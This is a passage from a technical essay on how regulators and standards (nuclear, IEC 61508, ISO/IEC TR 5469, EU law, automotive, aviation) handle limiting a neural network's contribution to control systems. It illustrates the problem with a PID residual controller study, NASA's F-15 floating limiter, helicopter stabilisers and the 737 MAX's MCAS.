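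The regulators also want developers to understand how the AI may fail. This matters even when a limiter restricts the AI's output, because a range of outputs is safe only for particular plant conditions. A valve movement that has little effect at full power might have a large effect during start-up, and someone has to work that out beforehand. Limiting the network's output at one plant also does not remove common-cause failure, in which the same network makes the same mistake at several reactors. For some uses, the regulators think the consequences may be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify.

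For safety systems that depend on software, ONR's Safety Assessment Principles already call for evidence of a good development process and independent checking of the finished product, so an applicant in Britain might have to supply both. The independent checking partly addresses the FAA's complaint that the draft aviation standard examines the process more than the model. It doesn't solve the technical problem, because the checker also has no accepted way to assign a failure probability to a network.

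Later publications have added few binding requirements for applicants. In October 2024 the NRC issued the final report of a study of gaps in its regulatory framework for AI. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade journal, reports that the NRC's regulatory guides on safety-related software are adequate for AI but may need complementary guidance. This assessment is surprisingly favorable, given that traceability and code coverage reveal so little about a trained network.

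The NRC held a public workshop on AI in September 2025 and announced its seventh a year later. Its *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* concerns the agency's own use of AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* in a series on good practice, which is separate from its safety standards. After an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which affects searches for newer American documents. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page, the new term covers the same technologies.

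### A learned signal beside a conventional controller

Researchers have already tried a residual policy on a nuclear control problem. Most reactor control loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. A PID controller can react only after an error appears, whereas a feedforward signal lets the system act on a change as it begins.

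Rigby, Wagner and colleagues trained networks to supply such a signal, *f*, which the system adds to the PID controller's output (*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control*, 2026). In their study, which involved Idaho National Laboratory, the task was to hold the temperature at a steam generator's outlet while the plant changed power by 9 to 15 percent a minute.

The researchers compared several training algorithms and found two promising. Deep Q-learning produced networks that select from a fixed set of corrections. These networks rejected disturbances better at steady state, but responded inconsistently when the temperature started away from its target. Proximal policy optimisation produced networks whose correction varies smoothly, except in a dead zone around zero where they make no correction. These networks gave the best combination of steadiness and accurate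 tracking, and computed each correction in about a millisecond.

The fault tests matter more for certification. The combined controller performed well when the learned signal was lost and less well when it stuck at a fixed value. In both cases, the PID controller kept the system stable and eventually returned it to a steady state.

The integral term explains much of this. Suppose the plant needs a valve 60 percent open and *f* sticks at +5. The integral term accumulates the error until the PID part settles at 55, and the total is right again. The temperature is wrong in the meantime, and a larger stuck value takes longer to correct. If *f* stuck at +70, the PID part would have to supply −10, and a controller that can't go below zero would never remove the error. The reassuring result depends on the size of *f* compared with the PID controller's range.

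The outcome also depends on the fault. A missing signal and a stuck one are both constant, and integral action removes constant disturbances. A network that keeps running but responds wrongly can produce a changing signal, which could make the loop oscillate if it swings at certain frequencies. An authority would also want to see tests of this kind of fault.

A demonstration on a real reactor followed in 2026. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that a team in Idaho adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Their software, which included a reinforcement learning model, calculated movements of an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power. The reactor's safety systems could override the software throughout. The experiment shows that this kind of control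 can work over a long-distance link, with separate systems protecting the reactor. It shows little about how the learned model behaves when it is wrong, because the task was undemanding and the reactor small.

### Putting the network above the loop

Some engineers would keep networks out of direct control. Farber (2023), in *Can We Use Machine Learning to Control Nuclear Power Plants?*, points to regulators' interest in determinism, simplicity, explainability and verifiability. Farber objects that many learning algorithms are stochastic or opaque, and that learned control has no history of verifiable stability. The objection about randomness is weaker for a frozen network, which normally gives the same output for the same input, but the objections about opacity and stability still apply.

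Farber would leave direct control to conventional methods and put machine learning in a supervisory role. In *Integration of Control Methods and Digital Twins for Advanced Nuclear Reactors*, Al Rashdan, Farber and colleagues (2022) describe the learned part as an optimiser that takes over decisions a human now makes between control systems. They warn that even a model retrained on plant data would falter in conditions it was not designed for.

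A limiter on the control output does not protect against a bad set-point, because a PID controller that works correctly will still follow it. One remedy is a command governor, an algorithm that changes a requested set-point if following it would break a constraint. In *Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting*, Almukhametov, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe governors as part of a wider move towards separating safety protection from economic optimisation.

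*Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Agarwal, 2025) compares a PID controller with predictive control on a mathematical model of PUR-1. Predictive control chooses among candidate commands by forecasting their effects, and in one version a neural network made the forecasts. That version's performance relative to PID depended on how often the controllers could act. When they could act every second, the mean squared tracking error was 0.000033 for PID and 0.0006 for the neural version. At an interval of 20 seconds, the neural version was slightly better than PID.

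At an interval of 5 seconds, however, its error jumped to 2.09, roughly 40,000 times that of PID. The optimiser, rather than the network, may be the cause. But an assessor who tested only intervals of 1, 10 and 20 seconds would have seen nothing wrong.

More training can greatly improve average performance without ruling out rare large errors. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write control-rod commands and tested it in a reactor simulator. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 scenarios raised the share of runs that ended within 1 percent of the target power from 6 to 92 percent, and eliminated errors above 10 percent from the sampled runs. But after 2,000 runs without such an error, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670 manoeuvres, at 95 percent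 confidence. The researchers present the model as one component of a safety architecture and have not yet addressed sensor faults or abnormal operation.

### IEC 61508 and the ordinary control system

Many process plants follow IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC list it among the standards relevant to AI, together with IEC 61513, which adapts it for nuclear plants. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that is rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 means a probability of failure on demand between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. Each higher level, up to SIL 4, divides both limits by ten.

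A plant can leave its control system outside this grading only if the system is independent of the safety systems and the engineers identify its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes. They also may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and they must support the rate they do claim with operating experience, a reliability analysis or an industry database. A new network has no operating record, so the engineers would have to rely on a reliability analysis, which is hard to do for errors that come from training.

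This rate affects the rest of the plant. Take a chemical reactor whose temperature controller fails dangerously 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or 0.088 times a year. If the company will tolerate an explosion once in 100,000 years, the emergency shutdown may fail on at most

10⁻⁵ / 0.088 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

of the occasions when it has to act, which puts it in SIL 3. Now suppose that a network in the controller makes dangerous failures ten times as frequent. The shutdown may then fail on only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of those occasions, which requires SIL 4, a level that process plants rarely attempt. If a limiter prevents the network from pushing the vessel to a dangerous temperature, the extra demands never arise and SIL 3 remains enough.

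Engineers often cite one line of IEC 61508 as a ban on AI in safety software. The 2010 edition's table of software architecture techniques marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

The "not recommended" entry covers only AI that forecasts faults, corrects them or supports maintenance and supervision, and the accompanying description is written for rules derived from a specification. The 2010 edition has no entry for a trained network that computes a valve position. A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended" after documenting the reasons and agreeing them with the assessor. The main obstacle for a network inside a safety function is the rest of the standard, which calls for engineers to specify the software and verify it against the specification.

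### Classes of use and technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, tries to fill this gap. It classifies an AI component by its use and by how well existing methods can assure it. Applied to the chemical reactor, the usage levels look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network decides when to shut off the feed |
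| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automatic decisions | A network checks the health of a shutdown sensor |
| B1, B2 | A tool used to develop a safety system, with or without automatic decisions | A network helps to write the shutdown code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network corrects the coolant valve, and its errors cause extra shutdowns |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Segregation keeps a production-planning network away from the shutdown system |

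A residual policy in the control system normally belongs at level C. If the limiter is tight enough, the developer could argue for level D because no permitted correction can cause a demand on the shutdown system. The argument about severity is the same as in aviation, except that it considers how often demands occur instead of the effect on an aeroplane.

Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I, the first of three technology classes. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but developers can identify additional properties and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no known set of properties and methods would do this. A small frozen network with a few inputs might plausibly reach Class II, since engineers can test and analyse it densely. Getting a large vision model into Class II would be harder.

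TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in preparation in 2025, and a technical specification ranks below a full international standard.

### European product law

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers can't certify their own safety components if these have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning. An independent body must certify them. The same rule applies to machinery with such a system built in, but only for that system.

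The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers frozen networks. A narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning in service, while a broad one covers any system whose behaviour came from training. The uncertainty only affects safety functions. A network that reduces a robot's speed to save energy falls outside this category on either reading, provided that no safety function depends on it.

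The Regulation also comes closer than most texts to capping what learned control may do. A self-evolving control system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. For a robot arm, this sets a boundary in metres, within which the network may compute the whole command. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also set the limits of each safety function, and neither learning nor an operator may change the settings in a way that creates a hazard.

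The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A network is generally high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs independent assessment under certain EU laws, or a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Manufacturers must manage known and foreseeable risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, but sets no limit on a network's share of control. For cars, as for aircraft, most of the duties are due to arrive through the sector's own laws.

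The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to the listed uses, including utilities, from 2 August 2026 and to safety components of products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A manufacturer can rely on the later dates only once the amendment is law.

### Road vehicles

The car industry has a way to classify mistakes that a network makes when nothing has broken, whereas aviation leaves open how to classify them. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and grades them by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs, and whether the driver could avoid the harm. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed. Under ISO 21448, a camera network that misses a pedestrian in low sun has a "functional insufficiency", and the low sun is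 a "triggering condition".

ISO 21448 therefore makes the search for failure conditions a central task. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers try to reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design, and to find the unknown ones through analysis and testing. They can never show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain, so they have to argue that what remains is acceptably small.

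ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, set requirements for the data, analyse the causes of errors, and gather the results into an assurance argument. They also monitor the component after release. The document is a publicly available specification, a provisional form that ISO uses before agreeing a full standard.

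UL 4600 requires an independent assessment of the safety case (its term for an assurance case), but no particular design or minimum number of test miles. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the developer must address or explain why they don't apply. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to check whether a claim still holds. For example, if the safety case depends on the network misjudging a gap in traffic at most once in 10,000 attempts, the operator must keep counting misjudgments to check that the rate stays within that limit.

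None of these documents limits how much a neural network may contribute, but vehicle regulation limits some steering functions. Under UN Regulation No. 79, certain lane-keeping systems on passenger cars may produce at most 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, and the driver must be able to override them with no more than 50 newtons of force on the steering control. As with reactivity in a nuclear plant, the limit applies to the function, so it is the same for a network and a conventional program. The regulation limits sideways acceleration rather than steering angle, so the permitted angle shrinks as speed rises.

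### One form of argument for several sectors

The texts differ more in the evidence they accept than in how they treat the network's share.

| Text | Cap on the neural share | Failure analysis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint nuclear paper | None; suggests conventional limits on output | Developers should understand how the AI can fail | Architecture, data, monitoring and tests, but not tests alone |
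| IEC 61508 | None | Required, including for control systems left outside the grading | Development process, verification, failure rates |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None | Advised | Varies with use and technology class |
| Machinery Regulation | No percentage; defined task and movement space | Risk assessment required | Independent assessment for self-evolving safety functions |
| AI Act | None | Known and foreseeable risks | Technical file, data controls, logs, accuracy and robustness results |
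| ISO/PAS 8800 | None | Required, including errors without a malfunction | Assurance argument, data and test results |
| UL 4600 | None | Required | Safety case, independent assessment, indicators from service |

A company that sells similar controllers to several industries could have to write a different safety argument for each. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, offers a common template. It provides a process and a set of partly written arguments for developers to complete.

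The process starts with the whole system. For the steam-generator controller, engineers might require that the learned signal never move the outlet temperature more than 5 degrees from its target. They then translate this component safety requirement into requirements that somebody can check on a model, such as a maximum error in the signal for every power level and rate of change in the declared domain. This translation deserves the closest review, because a network can meet the error limit and still be unsafe if the limit was wrong.

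The next stages cover the data, the training and the verification of the trained model, much as in EASA's W-shaped process. In the last stage, developers integrate the model with the rest of the system, test it in operating scenarios, record its erroneous behaviour and show how the system handles it. The limiter would appear at both the start and the end of the argument, because it affects what the system requires of the network and what happens when the network fails.

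AMLAS does not cap the neural contribution or specify how much evidence is enough. It also assumes supervised learning with a model trained before use, so a developer would have to adapt it for a controller like that of Rigby and colleagues.

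## What does limiting the size of a neural contribution mean?

The nuclear regulators suggest that conventional systems could limit an AI component's outputs, and under aviation's severity classes an applicant benefits from showing that the worst output does little harm. Neither approach includes a way to measure an output's size. A limit of "at most 10 percent" could refer to the elevator's travel, to the network's share of the command at a given moment, or to an average over the flight. A network can easily meet one of these limits and break another.

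### Seven measures

Let *n*(*t*) be the term the network adds to the command, after any limiter is applied. Let *u*(*t*) be the total command and *u*₀(*t*) the command the baseline controller would have issued from the same sensor readings without the network.

Suppose the network in the pitch hold varies its correction smoothly between +2 and −2 degrees with a period of four seconds, so that *n*(*t*) = 2 sin(π*t*/2). The baseline controller commands a steady 3 degrees, and the elevator can travel 25 degrees either way.

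| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Peak amplitude | Largest size of *n* | 2 degrees |
| Rate of change | Largest size of d*n*/d*t* | 3.1 degrees per second |
| Percentage of actuator range | Peak amplitude divided by the available travel | 8 percent |
| Ratio to total output | Size of *n* divided by the summed sizes of *n* and *u*₀ | Varies from 0 to 40 percent |
| Accumulated effect | ∫*n* d*t*, or the average of *n*² | Zero over each full swing, or 2 square degrees |
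| Sensitivity to input (Lipschitz constant) | Smallest *L* for which the output never changes by more than *L* times the change in input | Depends on the network, not on this one signal |
| Distance from the baseline | Largest size of *u* − *u*₀ | 2 degrees |

The percentage depends on the choice of denominator. If an elevator travels 25 degrees up but only 15 down, a 2.5-degree correction is 10 percent of the upward travel and 17 percent of the downward travel.

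When a machine has several actuators, a limit can apply to the correction for each actuator, to the overall size of the correction, or to both. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) add a learned correction to the commands of walking and wheeled robots. They limit both the correction for each joint and the overall size, which is the square root of the summed squares. On their 12-jointed robot dog, an overall limit of 1 alone would let a single joint receive the whole correction, while a limit of 1 per joint alone would let the overall size reach √12, or about 3.5.

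A designer can also build the bound into the network instead of clipping its output. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) compute the correction as a gain times a matrix of weights times a list of features, and cap all three. The size of the correction then can't exceed

*g*_max × *W*_max × Φ_max

whatever fault the robot has suffered. In both of these papers, though, the policy underneath is itself a neural network. The bound applies to the correction, while the neural contribution, as an approving authority would have to count it, is the whole command.

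### Cases that defeat the measures

The ratio to total output is probably the worst of the seven, although it sounds closest to what people mean by a network's "share". In steady flight the baseline controller may command almost nothing, so a harmless correction of 0.01 degrees can make up nearly all of the output. When both terms are zero, the ratio is undefined. Dividing by the total command *u* is no better, because a baseline command of +3 degrees and a correction of −3 degrees add up to zero. A 10 percent cap on the ratio would also allow the largest corrections when the baseline command is largest, which is often when a wrong correction does the most damage.

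Feedback distorts the ratio as well. If the network's output sticks at +2 degrees, the baseline controller eventually offsets it with about −2 degrees, as the PID controller did in the Idaho steam-generator study. The network's share is then 50 percent, although the network is causing the whole problem.

**Set-points and gains.** A network that only chooses the set-point adds nothing to the sum, so its peak amplitude, rate and percentage of range are all zero. But if it sets 15 degrees nose-up instead of 5, the baseline controller with *K*ₚ = 1.5 immediately moves the elevator by an extra 15 degrees. Distance from the baseline does include this movement. A practical limit would restrict the set-point itself, for example to within 2 degrees of the pilot's request.

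Gains are harder to deal with. If the network raises *K*ₚ from 1.5 to 4.5, the command doesn't change while the error is zero. But the larger gain may make the loop unstable, and then the first gust starts a growing oscillation. Engineers would have to limit the gain to a range and show that the loop remains stable throughout it, including while the gain is changing.

Adding a correction can also have the same effect as changing a gain. Suppose the network's correction is *w* × *e*, a weight times the error. The proportional part of the command is then *K*ₚ*e* + *we* = (*K*ₚ + *w*)*e*, the same as if the gain were *K*ₚ + *w*. An amplitude limit still caps the correction's size, but it doesn't prevent this change in gain when the error is too small for the correction to reach the limit.

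Small pushes can add up through resonance if they come at the right moments, as they do on a swing. In a simple oscillating system with damping ratio ζ, a push that alternates at the natural frequency eventually produces a response 1/(2ζ) times as large as a steady push of the same size. With ζ = 0.05, that factor is 10, so a correction alternating between +0.5 and −0.5 degrees would eventually have the effect of a steady 5-degree deflection, twice the largest hardover that a 2.5-degree limiter allows. The response takes about seven cycles to reach nearly 90 percent of its full size.

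A rate limit helps against fast resonances, such as the bending of a fuselage. A correction of amplitude *A* that oscillates at ω radians per second has a peak rate of *A*ω, so a limit of 2 degrees per second allows only 0.2 degrees of amplitude at 10 radians per second. At 0.5 radians per second it allows 4 degrees, so it adds no protection beyond the amplitude limit.

The signed total ∫*n* d*t* measures accumulated effect, so it suits a machine that stores its inputs. If a network holds a valve slightly too far open for an hour, the total indicates roughly how much extra liquid is in the tank. But it doesn't detect resonance, because the network's pushes cancel over each swing. The mean square detects an oscillation but doesn't distinguish it from a steady push of similar strength.

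The mean square can also fall without the learned contribution getting smaller. In the cerebellar study, Jayasinghe and colleagues treat a persistently high value as a sign that the robot's original policy no longer fits its body. They then retrain the policy, or fit a fixed adapter, to absorb the correction. The measured correction shrinks towards zero because the same learned behaviour is now counted as part of the base.

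**Sensitivity.** A network that always outputs 25 degrees has a Lipschitz constant of zero, the best possible score, and holds the elevator hard over for the whole flight. A network that flips between −0.1 and +0.1 degrees at some threshold has no finite constant, yet may be harmless. Sensitivity therefore can't replace an amplitude limit, but it does supply a useful link between measures:

rate of change of output ≤ *L* × rate of change of input

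Because an aircraft's speed and attitude change at a limited rate, a small *L* also limits how fast the network can move the elevator. This limit no longer holds when a sensor fails and its reading jumps, which is when it would be most useful. The value of *L* also depends on the units of the inputs, so it means little without a stated scaling of airspeed relative to pitch angle.

**Distance from the baseline** is the most general measure and the hardest to calculate. Comparing the two commands at one moment is easy if the baseline controller runs alongside the network. But a 1-degree difference that lasts a minute takes the aircraft to a different place, where the baseline controller would receive different readings. Comparing whole flight paths means simulating the flight twice with the same gusts, and the result is only as accurate as the simulator. If the aircraft can't fly without the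 network, there is no baseline command to measure from.

Direction matters too, because two corrections of the same size can have opposite effects. The authority-regulating scheme of Jayasinghe and colleagues compares the sign of the correction with that of the original command for each joint and shrinks the correction where they disagree. Together with limits on size and adjustments based on performance, this cut recovery time after a sudden change by up to 87 percent for the robot dog in simulation and by 19.5 percent in tests on physical robots. The researchers prove that the direction test never increases opposition to the original command, but say that this is not a stability theorem. The test relies on the original command still being broadly right. If the original controller is overcorrecting, a good correction has to oppose it, and the test shrinks that correction.

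### Keeping a learned model term small

Limiting a network's contribution takes a different form when the network is part of a plant model, because its output feeds into a prediction and never reaches the actuator directly. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (Yin, Le Guen et al., 2020) proposes a training method, APHYNITY, that keeps the learned part of such a model as small as possible while still fitting the data.

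They describe the system by how its state *X* changes over time and split that change into two terms:

d*X*/d*t* = *F*ₚ(*X*) + *F*ₐ(*X*)

*F*ₚ comes from known physics and has a few unknown parameters, and *F*ₐ is a neural network. For a swinging pendulum, *F*ₚ might include gravity but not friction, leaving *F*ₐ to model the friction.

Fitting the data does not determine how to divide the dynamics between the physical model and the network, because the network could learn gravity too and predict the motion just as accurately. APHYNITY therefore looks for the physical model and learned term with the smallest ‖*F*ₐ‖ among the pairs that reproduce the observed motion. If the physics already explains everything, the learned term should vanish.

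Yin and colleagues prove that a best split exists if every possible system has at least one nearest member in the set of available physical models, and that it is unique if every system has exactly one. A straight line drawn on paper meets this stricter condition because every point on the paper has a single nearest point on the line, but a circle does not, because its centre is equally close to every point on it. Many common families of physical models meet the stricter condition, including every closed convex set under the usual squared-error measure of distance.

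In training, the method repeatedly simulates the motion from its starting point and minimises

‖*F*ₐ‖ + λ × (error between simulated and observed motion)

It raises λ after each step in proportion to the remaining error. The penalty for misfit therefore increases steadily until the network's contribution grows just large enough to remove the misfit. On simulated pendulums, waves and chemical reactions, fitting the combined model recovered the physical parameters better than fitting the incomplete physics alone.

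For certification, keeping the network's contribution "as small as the data allow" is a weaker property than the phrase suggests. Suppose a spring's true force is *ax* + *bx*³, the physical model has only a linear term θ*x*, and the data are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The learned term is smallest when θ = *a* + 0.6*b*, which leaves the network to supply *b*(*x*³ − 0.6*x*). At *x* = 1 this is 0.4*b*, less than half of the cubic force that the physical model omits, because the linear term supplies the rest. At *x* = 2, outside the data, the network would have to supply 6.8*b*, but its training does not constrain its output there.

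The norm is also an average over the training data, so the term can be large in a rarely visited state. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes soft constraints, which penalise a violation during training, from hard constraints, which the model must satisfy exactly. An applicant who wants to claim a maximum needs a hard constraint, such as clipping *F*ₐ when the model runs.

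Even a clipped model term can have a large effect on the command. Suppose a predictive controller scores 5 degrees of up elevator at 1.00 and 5 degrees of down elevator at 1.01, and picks the lower score. A learned adjustment of 0.02 to one of the predictions reverses the choice and moves the elevator by 10 degrees. The minimal norm is a good way to keep a model interpretable, but the engineers still have to limit what the controller does with the model.

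### Helicopter stabilisers

A component can evidently be useful even with only a small share of the controls. Helicopters have long carried automatic equipment whose authority is deliberately limited. Many are unstable without constant small corrections, so a stabiliser measures the motion and adds its own inputs to the pilot's. In March 2026, the FAA's *Rotorcraft Loss of Control Prevention/Recovery Systems* (2026) described such equipment as a way to prevent some loss-of-control accidents, including those that follow an unplanned flight into cloud.

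Key and Heffley (2002), in *Piloted Simulator Investigation of Techniques to Achieve Attitude Command Response*, describe the usual arrangement on US Army helicopters. It has two actuators with opposite limits:

- The series servo adds to the pilot's input without moving the stick. It is fast, covering about 100 percent of the travel per second, but has only about ±10 percent authority.
- The trim servo moves the stick as well, so the pilot feels it. It has full authority but moves at only about 10 percent of full travel per second.

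The pilot still has 90 percent of the control to counter a series servo that goes hard over, and has time to notice a trim servo that runs away. In general, a component with amplitude limit *A* and rate limit *R* can move the controls by at most the smaller of *A* and *R* × τ before somebody reacts, where τ is the reaction delay. With a delay of one second, either servo can move the controls by 10 percent of their range. With three seconds, the series servo is still limited to 10 percent, but the trim servo can reach 30 percent.

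US rules do not prescribe these percentages. The current rule for large helicopters, *Stability augmentation, automatic, and power-operated systems* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires that a pilot be able to counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength. The aircraft must also remain safely controllable after any single failure, at any approved speed or altitude. Under a separate eCFR provision, an autopilot malfunction must not cause hazardous loads or deviations, assuming corrective action begins within a reasonable time.

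The FAA's circular *Approval Basis for Automatic Stabilization Equipment (ASE) Installations in Rotorcraft* (1963) gives an idea of what "reasonable" has meant. The agency advised applicants to work out what signal any single failure could produce and to inject it in flight, in every manoeuvre for which they wanted approval. The pilot then waited one to three seconds before correcting in cruise and one second in a climb, but corrected immediately during take-off, landing, hovering and manoeuvring, when the pilot would already be paying close attention. The manufacturer also had to record the authority for each axis, with its tolerances, in the aircraft's specifications.

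This is a much better model for neural networks than a bare percentage, because it tests the consequence of the limit. But the injected signal represents a broken part, so for a network the applicant would also have to inject oscillations near a resonance.

Tight limits also have a drawback, as Key and Heffley's simulator trials showed. They wanted the stick to command the helicopter's attitude, which makes flying in poor visibility easier, while limiting the series servo to ±10 percent. In larger manoeuvres the servo reaches its limit and the helicopter reverts towards its natural behaviour. If that behaviour is unstable or poorly damped, the pilot faces an unpredictable change mid-manoeuvre. The researchers used the trim servo to share the work, and faded out part of the feedback over about five seconds when the series servo reached its limit. Modest use of the trim servo improved pilots'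 ratings, especially around the hover.

They took ±10 percent as given because raising it could require new hardware and requalification. The figure therefore reflects a generation of helicopters and what their pilots could counteract. It gives no reason to think that 10 percent is safe for a network on another machine.

### NASA's F-15 and the floating limiter

In 2006, NASA tested a neural controller, the Intelligent Flight Control System, on a piloted, heavily modified F-15 fighter. The system was meant to help a pilot keep control after the aircraft was damaged. Its networks kept learning in flight, so they would count as learning AI and fall outside every current draft standard.

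In this design, the pilot's stick sets a desired motion, a simplified model of the aircraft calculates the control-surface movements that should achieve it, and a PID controller corrects the remaining error. The network adds another command, a sum of its inputs, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes note in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that adding this command in parallel is mathematically equivalent to changing the controller's gains. The team capped the weights and called the result a limited-authority system, but the network's output could still grow with its inputs.

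The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, so a hardover was the main worry. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the first safeguard, a monitor that disconnected the network when the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, angles and accelerations. When the engineers injected a nose-up hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 *g*, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 *g*. A limit on the aircraft's response therefore acts too late if the response is still growing when the limit is reached. In a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped, because sideways acceleration stayed below the threshold.

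A plain amplitude limit would not have worked either, since the network needed large commands to compensate for a jammed tail surface. The team instead built a "floating limiter" into the aircraft's ordinary flight control computers. In the version that Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, set out, a window follows the network's signal *s*. At each time step its upper edge becomes the smaller of

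*s* + Δ and (previous upper edge) + *R* × (time step)

where Δ is the width of the permitted jump and *R* the drift rate. The lower edge works the same way in reverse. Within the window, the signal may change as fast as it likes. If it pushes against an edge, the limiter clips it and a counter starts, and if it stays there too long, the system returns to conventional control. A slow signal could drag the window along with it indefinitely, so a separate fixed limit caps the total range.

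Larson and colleagues report that the network's pitch-axis command, an angular acceleration, had a window of 52 deg/s², a range limit of 300 deg/s² and a persistence limit of 0.10 seconds. After one of the simulated tail failures, the drift rate was 60 deg/s² per second. A sudden hardover starting from zero could therefore reach about 52 + 60 × 0.10 = 58 deg/s², about a fifth of the permitted range, before the system disconnected the network. A command that rose just within the drift rate could reach the full 300 deg/s² in five seconds while staying inside the window. The design therefore protects strongly against abrupt faults but relies on the pilot for gradual ones.

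With the floating limiter, the pitch hardover that had peaked at 10.5 *g* reached about 2.3 *g*. The engineers also simulated a hardover at every half-second of each planned manoeuvre, or 40 hardovers for a 20-second manoeuvre, and calculated the forces on the airframe. This was sensible because the damage from a fault depends on what the aircraft is already doing. In one case with a simulated canard fault, the loads exceeded 200 percent of the design limit without the floating limiter and stayed well below 80 percent with it.

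Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the limiter caused no nuisance disconnections in flight with normal piloting but disconnected the system a few times during aggressive flying. The network had mixed results. Two pilots flew in formation with one tail surface frozen and scored the handling from 1 (best) to 10. With the network on, one pilot gave fine tracking scores of 2 and 3. The other gave the sideways axis a 7 in two of the three cases, after the aircraft began to roll back and forth as pilot and controller worked against each other.

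Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking to one weight, which fed roll motion into the pitch command. Another weight could have cancelled this side effect, but it hardly changed during the task because the roll errors all fell inside a dead zone that stopped the network from learning from small errors. The first weight and every other quantity the team had limited were within bounds, but the combination still made the aircraft harder to fly. The weights were not harmful in every case, since the same network reduced unwanted roll by about 30 percent near the aircraft's natural frequency for the other pilot.

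In the same programme, the network's share depended on the strength of the conventional controller next to it, which is a practical problem for measuring that share. Early versions of the controller had very high gains and did most of the compensating, leaving the network a minor role. Those gains risked exciting vibrations in the airframe, so the engineers reduced them, and Bomben and colleagues report that the network then had to contribute significantly more. A manufacturer could therefore lower a network's apparent share by raising the conventional controller's gains, and make the aircraft less safe in doing so.

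### MCAS and the limit on each activation

The clearest warning about authority limits is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was conventional software with no neural network. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX to adjust how the airliner handled when its nose was high relative to the airflow. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, which is the whole tailplane.

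Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when sensors measured both a high angle to the airflow and a high *g* load. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original, and removed the *g* condition. A single faulty airflow-angle sensor could now trigger MCAS.

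A larger movement at low speed is not necessarily more dangerous, because the tailplane has less force on it. But the limit is part of a safety argument, so changing it means rechecking every assumption that depended on the old value, including how quickly a crew would recognise the fault and what other alarms they would face.

The limit also applied to each activation separately. If the crew used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset, and five seconds after they released the switches it could move the stabiliser another 2.5 degrees nose-down. Suppose a pilot recovers 2 degrees after each activation. The stabiliser then ends each cycle 0.5 degrees further nose-down, and after five cycles it has moved 2.5 degrees net, even though no single activation exceeded the limit. If the pilot's corrections get shorter, it moves further still.

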